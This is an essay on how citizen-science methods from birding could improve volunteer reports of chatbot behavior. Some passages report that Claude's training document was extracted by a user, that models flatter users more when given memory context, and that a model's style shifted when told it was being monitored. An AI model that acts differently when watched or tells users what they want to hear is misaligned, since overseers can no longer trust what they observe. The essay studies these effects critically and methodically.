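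But this reasoning works only if the software was choosing tokens partly at random. Without randomness, even an invented document would come out almost the same every time, and neither Willison nor Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* gives Weiss's settings. Gizmodo does report that Reddit users obtained passages with identical wording, which were more valuable than another regeneration because they came from other people's conversations.

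Even perfect repetition couldn't show where the text came from, because the model might have memorized a document that someone outside Anthropic wrote and posted online. Willison knew about the extraction but waited to write about it until someone had confirmed it.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

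Her statement settled the main question, but it did not confirm any particular sentence or establish how much of Claude's behavior came from the document. Anthropic published a full version in January 2026, under the name "constitution". Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it was more than 35,000 tokens long, over twice the length of the extracted text. The difference doesn't show how much Weiss had missed, because Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document.

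A reviewer who relied on past experience would have held this report back, because most earlier documents of the kind were made up, just as most pewees reported in March may be starlings. Weiss also expected the document to be made up, but he had an easy way to test it.

### When users check one another's reports

A project with many volunteers might ask them to review reports. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with reports of bias and other harm in AI-generated images. They built a website that helps ordinary users compare images, write reports and discuss one another's findings. In their study, 45 students examined the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports, which 84 paid online workers then judged.

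On average, about 80% of the workers said they could see why the reporter found the images harmful. When agreement was low, the usual cause was unclear writing. In a few cases, though, most of the workers did not understand a harm that everyone on the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that those reports came from people in minority groups that few of the workers belonged to.

This check helps find reports that make sense, but it doesn't show whether the behavior recurs. One student noticed that the pictures for "Pakistani people" were lower quality than those for "Indian people". A worker could agree that this would be unfair without knowing whether the next hundred pictures would show the same gap. To find out, a reviewer would need to generate both sets many times.

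Deng and colleagues also interviewed people who test generative AI at technology companies. The testers wanted someone to verify the reports, but said this was difficult because they had no correct answers to compare them with and because an unusual report might be the most important one. Several thought discussions between users would add to the majority votes their teams relied on, because people who disagreed gave their reasons. California's bird committee gets the same benefit by keeping its members' comments for later rounds.

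A larger study suggests that people are poor judges of which findings matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, so their collection can't show how common such differences are. They then asked 500 people which case in each pair more deserved a review.

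People who saw the same pair of cases picked the same one only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But combining their 8,010 choices showed about 70 of the 306 cases to be clearly higher or lower in priority, compared with about 17 if everyone had chosen at random.

Some participants dismissed cases that matched stereotypes they believed. In one case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. This result is extreme, but a participant called it believable, and the case ranked 276th out of 306. These participants made the same kind of mistake as a bird reviewer who accepts a report of a common species without checking it.

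Reruns gave much steadier results than the participants did. When Alexander and colleagues ran the 306 cases on a Gemini model and a Qwen model, the groups' choices followed the same order in 93% and 94% of cases. This was a harder test than repeating the cases on GPT-5.4 because it checked whether the pattern extended to other models.

Software could also help read the reports, but it might weaken the human check. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught more faults in shopping chatbots with AI assistance, but often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the software's.

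### Who counts as an expert

A rarities committee can choose people who have correctly identified thousands of birds. Chatbots have no equivalent group whose judgment everyone trusts.

Developers know the most about how they trained a model and the system it runs in. Only Anthropic could confirm the document Weiss extracted, and only its staff could open the Claude Code sessions that users complained about. But developers also have a stake in what a review finds. In the WeAudit interviews, some practitioners said they would prioritize findings that surprised users, and one explained that these were likely to attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that companies partly want to avoid bad publicity.

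Enthusiasts are independent of the companies, and the best of them have read far more odd transcripts than most developers. Their weakness is that they get attached to theories. Someone who has spent a year arguing for or against the idea that models have hidden preferences will find it easy to interpret an ambiguous remark in a way that fits their position.

Britain's two committees are a model for keeping such theories separate from the observations. One panel could vote on whether the chatbot did what the report describes, using the transcript and reruns. A second vote would decide what caused it. Developers could give evidence for the second vote but would not take part in either, much as museum and genetics specialists advise the voting members of the British Birds Rarities Committee. The panel should include people with opposing theories, and they should vote before discussing the report,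 as in California.

Reviewers could also judge the behavior before they learn who reported it or what the reporter thinks it means. Similarly, when Alexander and colleagues checked their scenarios for wording that gave away the group they were testing, two researchers read each scenario without knowing whether it concerned race, gender or politics.

Under these rules, a panel could have accepted within days that Claude Opus 4.5 reliably produced the document Weiss found, and marked the document's origin as unproven. Askell's statement would then have been the new evidence needed to reopen the question of its origin.

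## Differences between observers, and observers who change what they observe

When a birder misses a bird, reviewers have no record to question, as they would if the birder had misidentified it. Some birders miss far more than others, and ecologists have learned to measure these differences and allow for them. Chatbot projects would need to do the same. The way someone talks to a chatbot also changes what it does, a problem that birders mostly avoid.

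### Scoring birders from their own lists

Johnston's *Using birdwatcher expertise to make every bird count* gives the example of ten birders who each walk around a park for an hour and come back with ten different lists. eBird can't test every participant, so *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling, Johnston and colleagues, 2015) estimates people's skill from lists they had already submitted. A species-accumulation curve shows how the number of species a birder reports grows with the time spent searching. The curve rises quickly at first, faster for better birders, and then flattens because any place has only so many species.

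Raw curves would be unfair to birders who live in poor habitat. The researchers therefore took complete checklists from six regions of the United States and modeled the number of species on each list from the season, habitat, start time, distance and party size. They also estimated a starting level and a rate of finding new species for each birder. A birder's score is the number of species the model predicts they would report on a standard imaginary outing that starts at 7 a.m. on September 1, lasts one hour and covers one kilometer of average habitat for the region.

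Birders in the top quarter reported nearly every species more often than birders in the bottom quarter. The gap was small for Wild Turkeys and Blue Jays, and large for gulls, flycatchers and secretive marsh birds. All the birders the researchers already knew to be experts were in the top quarter. Birders also improved with practice, and in the model they improved as much between their first and tenth lists as between their tenth and hundredth.

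Because the score counts species, a birder who guesses freely can score well unless reviewers catch the guesses. The score also rests on little data for the typical birder in either group, who had submitted fewer than ten lists.

Analysts use the score as a predictor, alongside duration and distance, when they model where a species lives. Adding it improved predictions in 93% of 120 models, by one standard measure. *Estimates of observer expertise improve species distributions from citizen science data* (2017) found that 197 of 200 species turned up more often on lists from people with higher scores. A birder's skill affected the chance of recording a species about as much as the length of the outing did. But correcting for skill barely changed the estimates of where species live, though it should matter more when the mix of observers changes over time.

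eBird's current method allows for people who get worse as well as better. According to Auer (2025), in *eBird Status and Trends Data Products Changelog*, the software first predicts the length of each list without knowing who made it. Suppose it expects 20 species and the birder reports 28. A list that long would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, which gives a score of about +1.6. The software then smooths each person's scores from list to list. Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, developed an index that follows each birder from year to year, since people learn, age and adopt new tools. It improved predictions for most species compared with a more rigid measure.

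### How a change of observer creates a false trend

The North American Breeding Bird Survey, a structured survey that began in 1966, shows what happens when analysts ignore differences between observers. Once a year, an observer drives a fixed route of about 39 kilometers, stops at 50 places and counts every bird seen or heard in three minutes at each one. Because the effort is almost constant, differences between observers are easier to see than in eBird.

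*Observer Differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey* (Sauer, Peterjohn and Link, 1994) covers counts up to 1991. Of the 2,293 routes with more than five years of data, only 367 had the same observer throughout. Newer observers tended to record more species than the people they replaced, and for many species they counted more birds.

Sauer and colleagues suspect that quality control was partly responsible. Coordinators could compare a newcomer's counts with the previous observer's. They were likely to be suspicious of someone who found fewer birds, but to accept someone who found as many or more. If so, the checks would have pushed counts upward over the years.

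To correct for this, the researchers fitted a line to each route:

ln(count + 0.5) = trend × year + observer's own level

The model estimates one trend for each route but a separate count level for each observer who worked it. If the count jumps when a new observer takes over, the model treats the jump as a difference between observers, not as population growth. Including observer levels reduced the share of 409 species that appeared to be increasing from 66.7% to 52.1%. However, the model also treats a real change in the bird population during a handover as a difference between observers.

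Observers also change during their time on a route, as they learn the stops and get used to counting everything in three minutes. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, removed each observer's first year on each route and recalculated the trends. The average trend across routes fell for 415 of 459 species, by 1.8 percentage points a year on average. A bias that large could make a population look stable while it shrank by about 30% over 20 years. The survey's regional estimates were much less affected, with a typical drop of 0.28 points, because they give less weight to routes whose observers each stayed only a few years.

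Here is an invented route where the number of birds never changes.

| Year | Birds present | Observer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ruth | 45 |
| 2 to 5 | 100 | Ruth | 50 each year |
| 6 | 100 | Sam | 63 |
| 7 to 10 | 100 | Sam | 70 each year |

A line fitted to all ten counts rises by nearly 6% a year. Allowing Ruth and Sam separate levels reduces this false trend to about 2% a year. Also dropping each observer's first year gives the correct trend of zero.

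Chatbot observers could easily create the same kind of trend, because companies keep releasing new models while the observers gain experience. Suppose two successive models both complain in 2% of conversations. If volunteers notice 60% of the complaints when they start and 80% by the time the newer model arrives, the recorded rate will rise from 1.2% to 1.6%, and the newer model will seem to complain a third more often. Unlike the Breeding Bird Survey, a chatbot project can fix this afterward by asking the volunteers to reread their old transcripts.

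### Hearing frogs that weren't there

Observer skill scores mostly help account for birds that people miss. To measure false positives, researchers have to know which birds were present, so some have tested observers with recordings.

In *Experimental investigation of false positive errors in auditory species occurrence surveys*, Miller, Weir and colleagues (2012) played known combinations of frog and toad calls through speakers outdoors, under conditions like those of a real survey. In each of 180 trials, 31 people, from novices to experts, decided whether each of 12 species was calling, for a total of 66,960 decisions. Everyone recorded several species that weren't playing, and on average 8.1% of the recorded detections were false.

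Some of the observers then received extra instruction to report only what they were sure of. Their false positives fell by 16% compared with the others', and they seemed to miss more calls, but both differences could be due to chance. Telling people this is therefore not enough to remove the errors.

*Experimental investigation of observation error in anuran call surveys* (McClintock, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) found that the best predictors of a person's error rate were an online test and a self-assessment, both completed before the experiment. Years of experience predicted it poorly. This is a good reason for a chatbot project to test volunteers directly instead of trusting those who have used chatbots the longest. Before starting, each volunteer could mark the same 100 saved conversations, for which the organizers had already agreed on the answers. The paper also recommends limiting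 the number of species that observers listen for, which supports keeping a chatbot checklist short.

People may know roughly how skilled they are without knowing when they have made a mistake. Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012), in *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*, tested volunteers online with recordings of common and rare birds that sound alike. When volunteers believed their records contained no errors, they were wrong about 73% of the time, whatever their skill. Experts made fewer mistakes overall, but they were more likely to report a rare bird falsely than a common one, while moderately skilled observers did the reverse. An enthusiast who has read thousands of strange chatbot transcripts may likewise mistake a remark for a rare behavior when a newcomer would take it as a joke.

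### When most flags are wrong

As with the pewees reported in March, false positives can outnumber the real cases of a rare behavior even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a careful observer reads 10,000 conversations, catches 80% of the real complaints and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations that contain none.

| | Behavior in 2% of conversations | Behavior in 0.1% of conversations |
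|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the behavior | 200 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 8 |
| Conversations without it | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| False flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are false | 38% | 93% |
| Rate the observer would report | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The observer is equally skilled in both columns, but would overstate the rate of the 0.1% behavior by a factor of about eleven.

False flags also hide differences between models. If one model showed the behavior in 0.1% of conversations and another in 0.2%, the observer would report rates of 1.08% and 1.16%, and most people would conclude that the two models were the same.

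Anyone who knows the observer's error rates can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the 2% behavior, this gives (2.58 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 2%. When a behavior is rare, a small error in the false-flag rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the project believed the false-flag rate was 0.9% when it was actually 1%, its estimate for the 0.1% behavior would more than double.

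A second reader is a better remedy, and needs to read only the 108 flagged conversations. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about six real cases and one false one will remain. But two people often misread the same ambiguous remark. If the second reader accepts half of the false flags, about 50 of them will remain, and nearly nine in ten confirmed cases will be wrong. A clear definition of a complaint would help, with examples of jokes and role-play that don't count.

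### How observers change a chatbot

Citizen-science standards assume that an observer either recorded an event correctly or didn't. A starling that imitates a pewee is still a starling, whatever the birder hopes to hear. But a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has written. Someone who asks "Aren't you tired of this?" invites a complaint, and someone who writes warmly about the inner lives of machines may get a different answer from someone who writes only about spreadsheets. Two observers can therefore report very different rates of the same behavior and both be accurate.

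A chatbot's memory feature can hide this influence. An enthusiast may open a new chat and assume it starts fresh, while the software gives the model notes about months of conversations on machine consciousness. If the chatbot then brings up its own preferences, the remark looks spontaneous to the user, but the notes may have prompted it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) measured some of these effects using two weeks of real context from each of 38 users. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study separated excessive agreement from reflecting a user's viewpoint. Agreement tended to rise when the models received context about the user, and memory profiles produced the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected users' viewpoints more with context, but only when they could infer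 those viewpoints from it.

This is strong evidence that a long-term user and a new user may see rather different behavior from the same model. Users' opinions may not cause the whole effect, since some models agreed more even when the added context was synthetic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these influences. It uses invented users and varies whether the profile matches the user, whether the earlier conversation is personal or analytical, and how closely the profile relates to the question.

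Merely telling a model that someone is watching may change its language. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether AI has consciousness. They changed only the instructions about observers, with 20 debates for each version. They measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and compared the last round with the first.

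| What the instructions said | Rise in variety of vocabulary | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are under monitoring and evaluation (no university named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditor is monitoring and evaluating you, with no humans watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
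| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The title is stronger than these results support. For vocabulary, the only clear difference was between models told that researchers were monitoring them and models told that researchers were merely their audience. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference between models told that researchers were monitoring them and models told that nobody was could be due to chance. The clearest effect was on length, but messages for an audience were only about 3% longer than the rest.

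Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that a second run gave almost the same averages. For three of the four versions they repeated, the two runs agree to a tenth of a percentage point. Chance would normally separate them by a point or two, so the second run may not have been fully independent.

The emotional tone of the messages did not differ measurably between the versions. The experiment is decent evidence that mentioning observers can change a model's style, but it didn't measure whether the model complains more or less often. Volunteers should still avoid announcing that they are studying the chatbot, or at least all announce it in the same words.

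### Separating the observer from the chatbot

A project can measure the observer's influence with a few simple controls. It would first give every observer the same prompts, perhaps five, to run ten times each with identical wording and follow-up messages before doing anything else. One prompt might ask for a summary of a dull report and then for nine more versions of it. These conversations would serve the same purpose as the fixed stops of the Breeding Bird Survey. If observers still got different rates of a behavior, differences in the prompts could not be the reason.

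Observers would then swap the prompts they normally use. Suppose that Ana records complaints in 10% of her conversations and Ben in 2% of his. Each of them runs the other's prompts, with these possible results:

| Ana with Ben's prompts | Ben with Ana's prompts | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Ana's prompts |
| 10% | 2% | Ana's account, her later messages or the way she marks complaints |
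| 2% | 2% | Ana's prompts in combination with something else about Ana |

About 200 conversations for each combination of person and prompts would nearly always be enough to distinguish 10% from 2%.

If the difference stays with Ana, she can repeat the same prompts in a fresh account with memory switched off and no custom instructions. She should alternate between the two accounts so that a model update affects both equally. If complaints drop to 2% in the fresh account, her stored history or instructions probably caused the rest. She could then restore one at a time to find out which.

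Ana and Ben should also mark each other's transcripts without knowing who held each conversation. If Ben finds complaints in only 2% of Ana's transcripts, they disagree about what counts as a complaint, and their chatbots may be behaving the same way.

The analysis then needs a term for each observer, as in the Breeding Bird Survey. For something that either happens or doesn't, analysts usually work with the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

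log-odds of a complaint = effect of the model + effect of the setting + effect of the observer

An analysis that ignores who held each conversation can show a difference between models where none exists. Suppose Ana gets complaints in 10% of her conversations and Ben in 2% of his, whichever model they use. Ana holds 90 of the project's 100 conversations with model A and Ben holds the other 10, while Ben holds 90 of the 100 with model B and Ana holds the other 10. The pooled complaint rates will be about 9% for A and 3% for B. The difference disappears when the analysis compares each person's conversations with A to the same person's conversations with B.

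This works only if people use more than one model. If Ana used only A and Ben used only B, no analysis could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the person. The organizers should assign models to volunteers, at least for the standard prompts. Observer terms will be especially important if a few enthusiasts supply most of the data. In eBird, the most active third of contributors submitted more than 90% of the records, according to the paper on learned filters by Kelling and colleagues.

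For chatbots, the observer term can also reflect real differences in how the chatbot behaves with different people. Ecologists correct for skill to estimate a bird population that doesn't depend on who is looking. But if Ana's friendly, searching conversations really do produce complaints 10% of the time and Ben's brisk ones 2% of the time, both rates are correct, and the 6% average might not describe anyone's conversations. The project should publish both rates and describe how each person talks to the chatbot.

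### Behavior that appears only after long rapport

Enthusiasts argue that some behavior appears only after a long and trusting conversation, so these controls, with five standard prompts in a fresh account, will never show it. The objection is fair, because long sessions do differ from short ones. Salamon's two copies of Claude complained only after many hours of introspective exercises, and someone who opened a new chat and asked for a story would not have seen those complaints.

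But this reply can excuse any failure to reproduce a report. If a second person sees nothing, the enthusiast can always say that the rapport was wrong. The enthusiast therefore needs to describe the rapport and make a prediction before the test. They might write, "I spend 40 turns discussing my work, thanking the chatbot and asking its opinion, but I never mention its feelings. If I then ask for a tenth summary of a dull report, it objects at least 20% of the time."

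The easiest test uses the saved conversation. A reviewer sends the last request 50 times after the original 40 turns, then 50 times after each of several substitutes, such as an equally long but businesslike conversation or a friendly one with a different user who has different interests. If the chatbot objects equally often after all of them, length alone may be responsible. If it objects often only after the original, something in that conversation matters, and the reviewer can replace parts of it to find out what.

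A single saved conversation might be a fluke, so the next test should use new people. Forty volunteers could each follow the enthusiast's description to build rapport with the chatbot. Half would hear beforehand that it tends to object to dull work, and the other half that it tends to stay cheerful. Readers who didn't know each volunteer's group would assess only the chatbot's final replies.

If the chatbot objected in 8 of the 20 conversations with volunteers who expected it to, and in 1 of the other 20, the volunteers' expectations probably shaped the conversations, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If it objected in 8 and 7 instead, and almost never in businesslike conversations of the same length, the enthusiast's claim would look much stronger.

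Enthusiasts can test their own rapport with a chatbot, even if they may say that nobody else can build the right kind because it took them months to learn. Before each of 40 conversations, the enthusiast tosses a coin to decide whether to build rapport or stick to business, and ends with the same request either way. A stranger then marks whether the chatbot objects in each final reply, without seeing the rest of the conversation. If it objects far more often after rapport, this person's way of talking brings out the behavior, and others can study the transcripts to learn how.

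## Cases in which amateur sightings misled science

Volunteers who expect a chatbot to complain may see complaints where someone without that expectation would see none. Observers in older fields have made similar mistakes in public, sometimes for decades. Four cases, involving Mars, a red panda, a woodpecker and the rare birds of Hastings, each lacked a different control. In three of them, experts either made the mistake first or lent it their authority, so it is unfair to treat the four as warnings about amateurs, as people often do. Scholars made the opposite mistake with meteorites, and two recent stories about AI partly resemble the older cases.

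### The canals of Mars

In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli, who ran the observatory in Milan, began mapping a network of fine straight lines on Mars. He called them *canali*, or channels. Percival Lowell, a wealthy American, built an observatory in Arizona to study the planet, and his team made 917 drawings of it between May 1894 and April 1895. Lowell concluded that intelligent beings had dug the canals to carry water across a drying world.

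Astronomers had reasons to take the lines on Mars seriously. Schiaparelli was a careful professional, and observers in several countries later drew lines in much the same places. But many of those observers had seen his maps and knew where to look.

Evans and Maunder, in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* (1903), tested whether people who had never heard of the canals would draw them too. Maunder was an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. The observers were boys from the nearby Royal Hospital School, mostly 12 to 14 years old, who knew nothing about the dispute. They sat, usually about twenty at a time, at measured distances from a disc a few inches across that showed part of Mars. The experimenters told them to draw everything they could see and be sure of, did not mention lines, and made sure nobody copied a neighbor.

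The most informative disc showed the planet's large dark regions, some winding marks like rivers and some small irregular marks, but no canals. Evans and Maunder used it in four of their 13 experiments and counted the canals in 55 of the drawings.

| Distance from the disc | Drawings | Canals drawn | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 feet | 15 | 46 | 3.1 |
| 23 to 26 feet | 12 | 51 | 4.3 |
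| About 28 feet | 8 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 33 to 38 feet | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

Some of the boys in front could see the small marks as they were, and most of those at the back couldn't see them at all. The boys in between couldn't quite make out the marks and saw them as lines. Together they drew twelve canals that appear on the recognized maps of Mars. Three boys drew the same short canal, which was not on the disc and apparently not on Schiaparelli's maps. The boys agreed because their eyes made the same mistake, though agreement between observers is usually reassuring.

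Skill didn't protect the boys from this error, as those who copied the main features most accurately generally drew the most canals. Practice made the error worse, since seven boys who moved to the back row after sitting closer drew more canals than the boys who had sat there before.

Evans and Maunder also ran the opposite test, using a disc with canals drawn on it. Ten of eleven boys drew the canals without hesitation. People can see a long line that is far thinner than the smallest dot they can see, so Evans and Maunder argued that every observer would have seen real lines like those on the maps. They therefore took the disagreement among observers as evidence against the canals. This argument is weaker than the rest of the paper, because the boys sat in a well-lit room and were not looking through miles of moving air, as astronomers were.

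These boys had no expectations, although the canals have become a standard example of expectation shaping what observers see. When the disc showed little more than the outlines of the dark regions, 19 boys drew no canals, so they needed some fine detail to turn into lines. Expectation probably mattered more for the astronomers, who had learned from earlier maps where the lines should be.

Lowell later tried to provide a voucher with *First photographs of the canals of Mars* (1906), which he presented as objective proof for other scientists, remarking that the observers did not need it. The images were tiny, and doubters could not find the lines in them. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through a much larger telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had drawn canals. Pictures of craters from the spacecraft Mariner 4 settled the matter in 1965.

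The observations lacked a control that tested observers on material for which the correct answer was known, like the frog recordings that researchers later used to measure error rates. No one ran the schoolboy experiment for 25 years, although it needed only drawings and a classroom.

### The red panda of Rotterdam

In 1978 a red panda escaped from Rotterdam's zoo. According to Popular Science's *A History Of Daring Red Panda Escapes*, someone found the animal dead just as newspapers published the story. Even so, about a hundred people across the Netherlands reported seeing it.

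The callers had good reason to believe a red panda was loose, because the zoo had said so. Normally, someone who glimpsed a cat or fox at dusk would have forgotten it, but now they had an exciting explanation for a reddish animal with a thick tail.

People reported seeing a red panda after it had died, and the discovery of its body showed that those sightings were false. Investigators of strange sightings almost never know the right answer in this way. The case gave its name to the "red panda effect", in which news of an unusual animal leads people to report seeing it.

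A hundred false reports are not evidence that most people are unreliable witnesses. The Netherlands had about 14 million inhabitants in 1978, so that was one report for every 140,000 people. At the same rate, 100 million chatbot users would produce about 700 false reports, which would look like overwhelming evidence if a forum collected them.

A zoo in Virginia had a similar experience after a red panda named Sunny vanished in 2017. Associated Press (2020) reported as many as 300 calls, from places as far apart as Williamsburg and North Carolina. When the zoo could follow up a tip, the animal turned out to be a fox or a raccoon. Nobody found Sunny, so a few of the other callers may have been right.

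The Rotterdam case misled a zoo and some newspaper readers more than it misled scientists, and the professionals involved were only trying to get the animal back. Still, it shows why a project needs to know how many reports it would get if there were nothing to see. A chatbot project could find out by adding a decoy to its checklist, a behavior the organizers know the model can't produce. If volunteers reported it anyway, the organizers would have a rough idea of how many of the other reports to doubt.

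### The ivory-billed woodpecker

The ivory-billed woodpecker was once the largest woodpecker in the United States. Logging destroyed most of its forest, and the last sighting that experts generally accept was in Louisiana in April 1944, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes Delisting 23 Species*. In February 2004 a kayaker named Gene Sparling reported one in a swamp forest in eastern Arkansas. Two experienced searchers went to look and saw it too. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Extinct Woodpecker Found* (2005) mentions five more sightings over the following months, recordings of the bird's double knock and a brief, grainy video.

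In April 2005, Fitzpatrick, Lammertink and 15 colleagues published *Ivory-billed Woodpecker (Campephilus principalis) Persists in Continental North America* in *Science*, announcing that the sightings and the video confirmed the existence of at least one male. Science News' *Alive and Knocking* describes a briefing in Washington the same day, attended by two cabinet secretaries and two senators. The audience watched a slowed-down video that mostly showed a man's knee and the side of a canoe. In the background, a large bird with white patches on its wings flew off into the trees.

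People had good reason to believe the report. John Fitzpatrick, who directed the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which runs eBird, said the bird in the video could not be any other species. The searchers knew birds well. Conservationists also badly wanted the report to be true.

But the same forests are home to the pileated woodpecker, a common bird that also has black and white wings. Sibley, Bevier and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on "Ivory-billed Woodpecker (Campephilus principalis) Persists in Continental North America"*, reanalyzed the video and concluded that none of the supposedly decisive features ruled out a normal pileated. Fitzpatrick's team had also argued that the bird beat its wings too fast to be a pileated. Collinson (2007), in *Video analysis of the escape flight of Pileated Woodpecker Dryocopus pileatus*, compared the video with footage of pileated woodpeckers fleeing in a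 similar way and found that some beat their wings just as fast. The key frames from Arkansas matched a pileated at least as well as an ivory-bill.

These papers don't prove that the bird was a pileated woodpecker. But if two species fit a blurred video equally well, the common one is far more likely. Most pewees reported in March may be starlings for the same reason.

A biologist at the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service told WFSU (2021) that the agency had spent about $2 million on the searches that followed, between 2005 and 2009, and found nothing conclusive. This failure is stronger evidence that the bird is extinct if the detection probability was high. If searchers had a 50% chance each year of clearly photographing a surviving bird, they would fail five years in a row only 3% of the time, compared with 59% of the time if the chance was 10%.

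People who think the bird survives argue that the chance of getting a good photograph is low. *A resolvable controversy in avian conservation* (2024) describes a wary bird that roams over huge swamps where visibility is poor. It notes that even a study in the 1930s, when everyone agrees the birds existed, produced only a few poor photographs away from the nest. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a good picture, but it isn't evidence that the bird survives, because searchers would also lack a good picture if it were extinct.

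New claims that the ivory-billed woodpecker survives have continued to appear. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, lists scientific papers that argue for survivors in Florida in 2006 and Louisiana in 2023. *Comments on "Echo of extinction"* (2025) defends a 2006 Louisiana video, arguing that the woodpecker in it is too large to be a pileated. It also describes five sightings by the same observer in five days.

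In 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to declare the ivory-billed woodpecker and 22 other species extinct. Two years later it declared 21 of them extinct but postponed its decision on the woodpecker, as Ramirez reported in *The ivory-billed woodpecker will not be listed as extinct*. The bird was still on the endangered list in July 2026. The agency's *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) schedules a final decision for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, when the agency will either remove the bird from the list or withdraw the proposal.

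An official at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which tracks extinctions worldwide, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal, in *Ivory-billed woodpecker, 22 other species extinct, US says*, that declaring a species extinct too early can cut off its funding and so cause it to die out. Because some ivory-billed woodpeckers might survive in Cuba, the union had not listed the species as extinct.

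An amateur made the first report of the ivory-billed woodpecker, but professionals turned it into an announcement. They lacked a panel of independent reviewers with footage of the common lookalike, the pileated woodpecker. Pileated woodpeckers are easy to find, and someone could have filmed them flying away from a canoe during the year or so between the video and the announcement. A beginner who reported an ivory-bill to eBird would have had to satisfy a skeptical reviewer, but many of the people best qualified to review this claim were on the team making it.

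### The Hastings Rarities

Between 1892 and 1930, collectors and ornithologists recorded an unusually large number of rare birds within about 20 miles of Hastings, on the south coast of England. Most were dead birds that local men had reportedly shot or found on beaches, and many went through the shop of George Bristow, a taxidermist and gunsmith. Wealthy collectors paid extra for rarities killed in Britain.

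These records were backed by voucher specimens, which were real birds that leading experts identified correctly. Respected local ornithologists examined about half of them fresh or newly mounted, and the journal *British Birds* published many of the records. Some experts had doubts by 1916, when the journal's editor, Harry Witherby, told Bristow that it would accept no more rarities unless the ornithologist Norman Ticehurst had seen them fresh. The number of new records then fell sharply, but the older ones stayed in the standard handbook for decades.

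For *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities* (1962), the statistician John Nelder collected 1,015 published occurrences of rare birds in Kent and Sussex, counting birds that turned up together as one occurrence. He compared the records from the Hastings area between 1895 and 1924 with those from the rest of Kent and the rest of Sussex, and with records from all three areas over the following 30 years.

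| | Fewer than 20 earlier English records | 20 to 99 | Less rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings area, 1895–1924 | 243 (47%) | 108 (21%) | 165 (32%) | 516 |
| All other areas and periods | 125 (25%) | 119 (24%) | 255 (51%) | 499 |

The Hastings area had nearly twice the usual share of the very rarest birds. If the true shares were equal and the occurrences were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in three trillion tries. The other five combinations of place and period agreed closely with one another, including Hastings after 1924, when the rarest group made up 26% of occurrences.

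Lost birds of very rare species normally turn up alone, but the rarest birds at Hastings also tended to arrive in groups. Hastings had 24 groups of three or more, compared with one in all the other areas and periods.

Nelder then asked what would have to be true if every record was genuine. An increase in birdwatchers could not explain the pattern, because their numbers had soared elsewhere without much change in the mix of species. The area was not unusually attractive to the rarest birds either, because fewer of them were reported there later. The Hastings observers would have had to find more than their postwar successors did while overlooking many of the less rare birds. Nelder thought this so unlikely that he called for a thorough investigation, though he did not accuse anyone.

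Max Nicholson and James Ferguson-Lees, the editors of British Birds, published their investigation in the same issue. They found a name for the person who had shot or found the bird in only 70 of 542 specimen records, and many of those names were too common to trace. A well-known ornithologist had seen the bird alive in only about 16 cases. Some details were hard to believe. A male and a female warbler, supposedly shot together in a Sussex garden in April 1897, turned out to belong to different species that seldom occur together.

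The editors rejected all 595 records, made up of 542 specimens and 53 related sightings, and recommended removing 16 species and 13 subspecies from the British list. Collectors could restore a record if they had better evidence for it. Ticehurst did this for one bluethroat before the issue was printed.

Nelder's comparison relied on records that people had chosen to publish, a weakness it shares with forum posts about chatbots. Several keen collectors around Hastings were competing for novelties, so they may not have written up a moderately rare bird that would have impressed someone in a quieter part of Kent. This could have raised the share of very rare birds in the records without any fraud, though it explains the 24 parties less convincingly.

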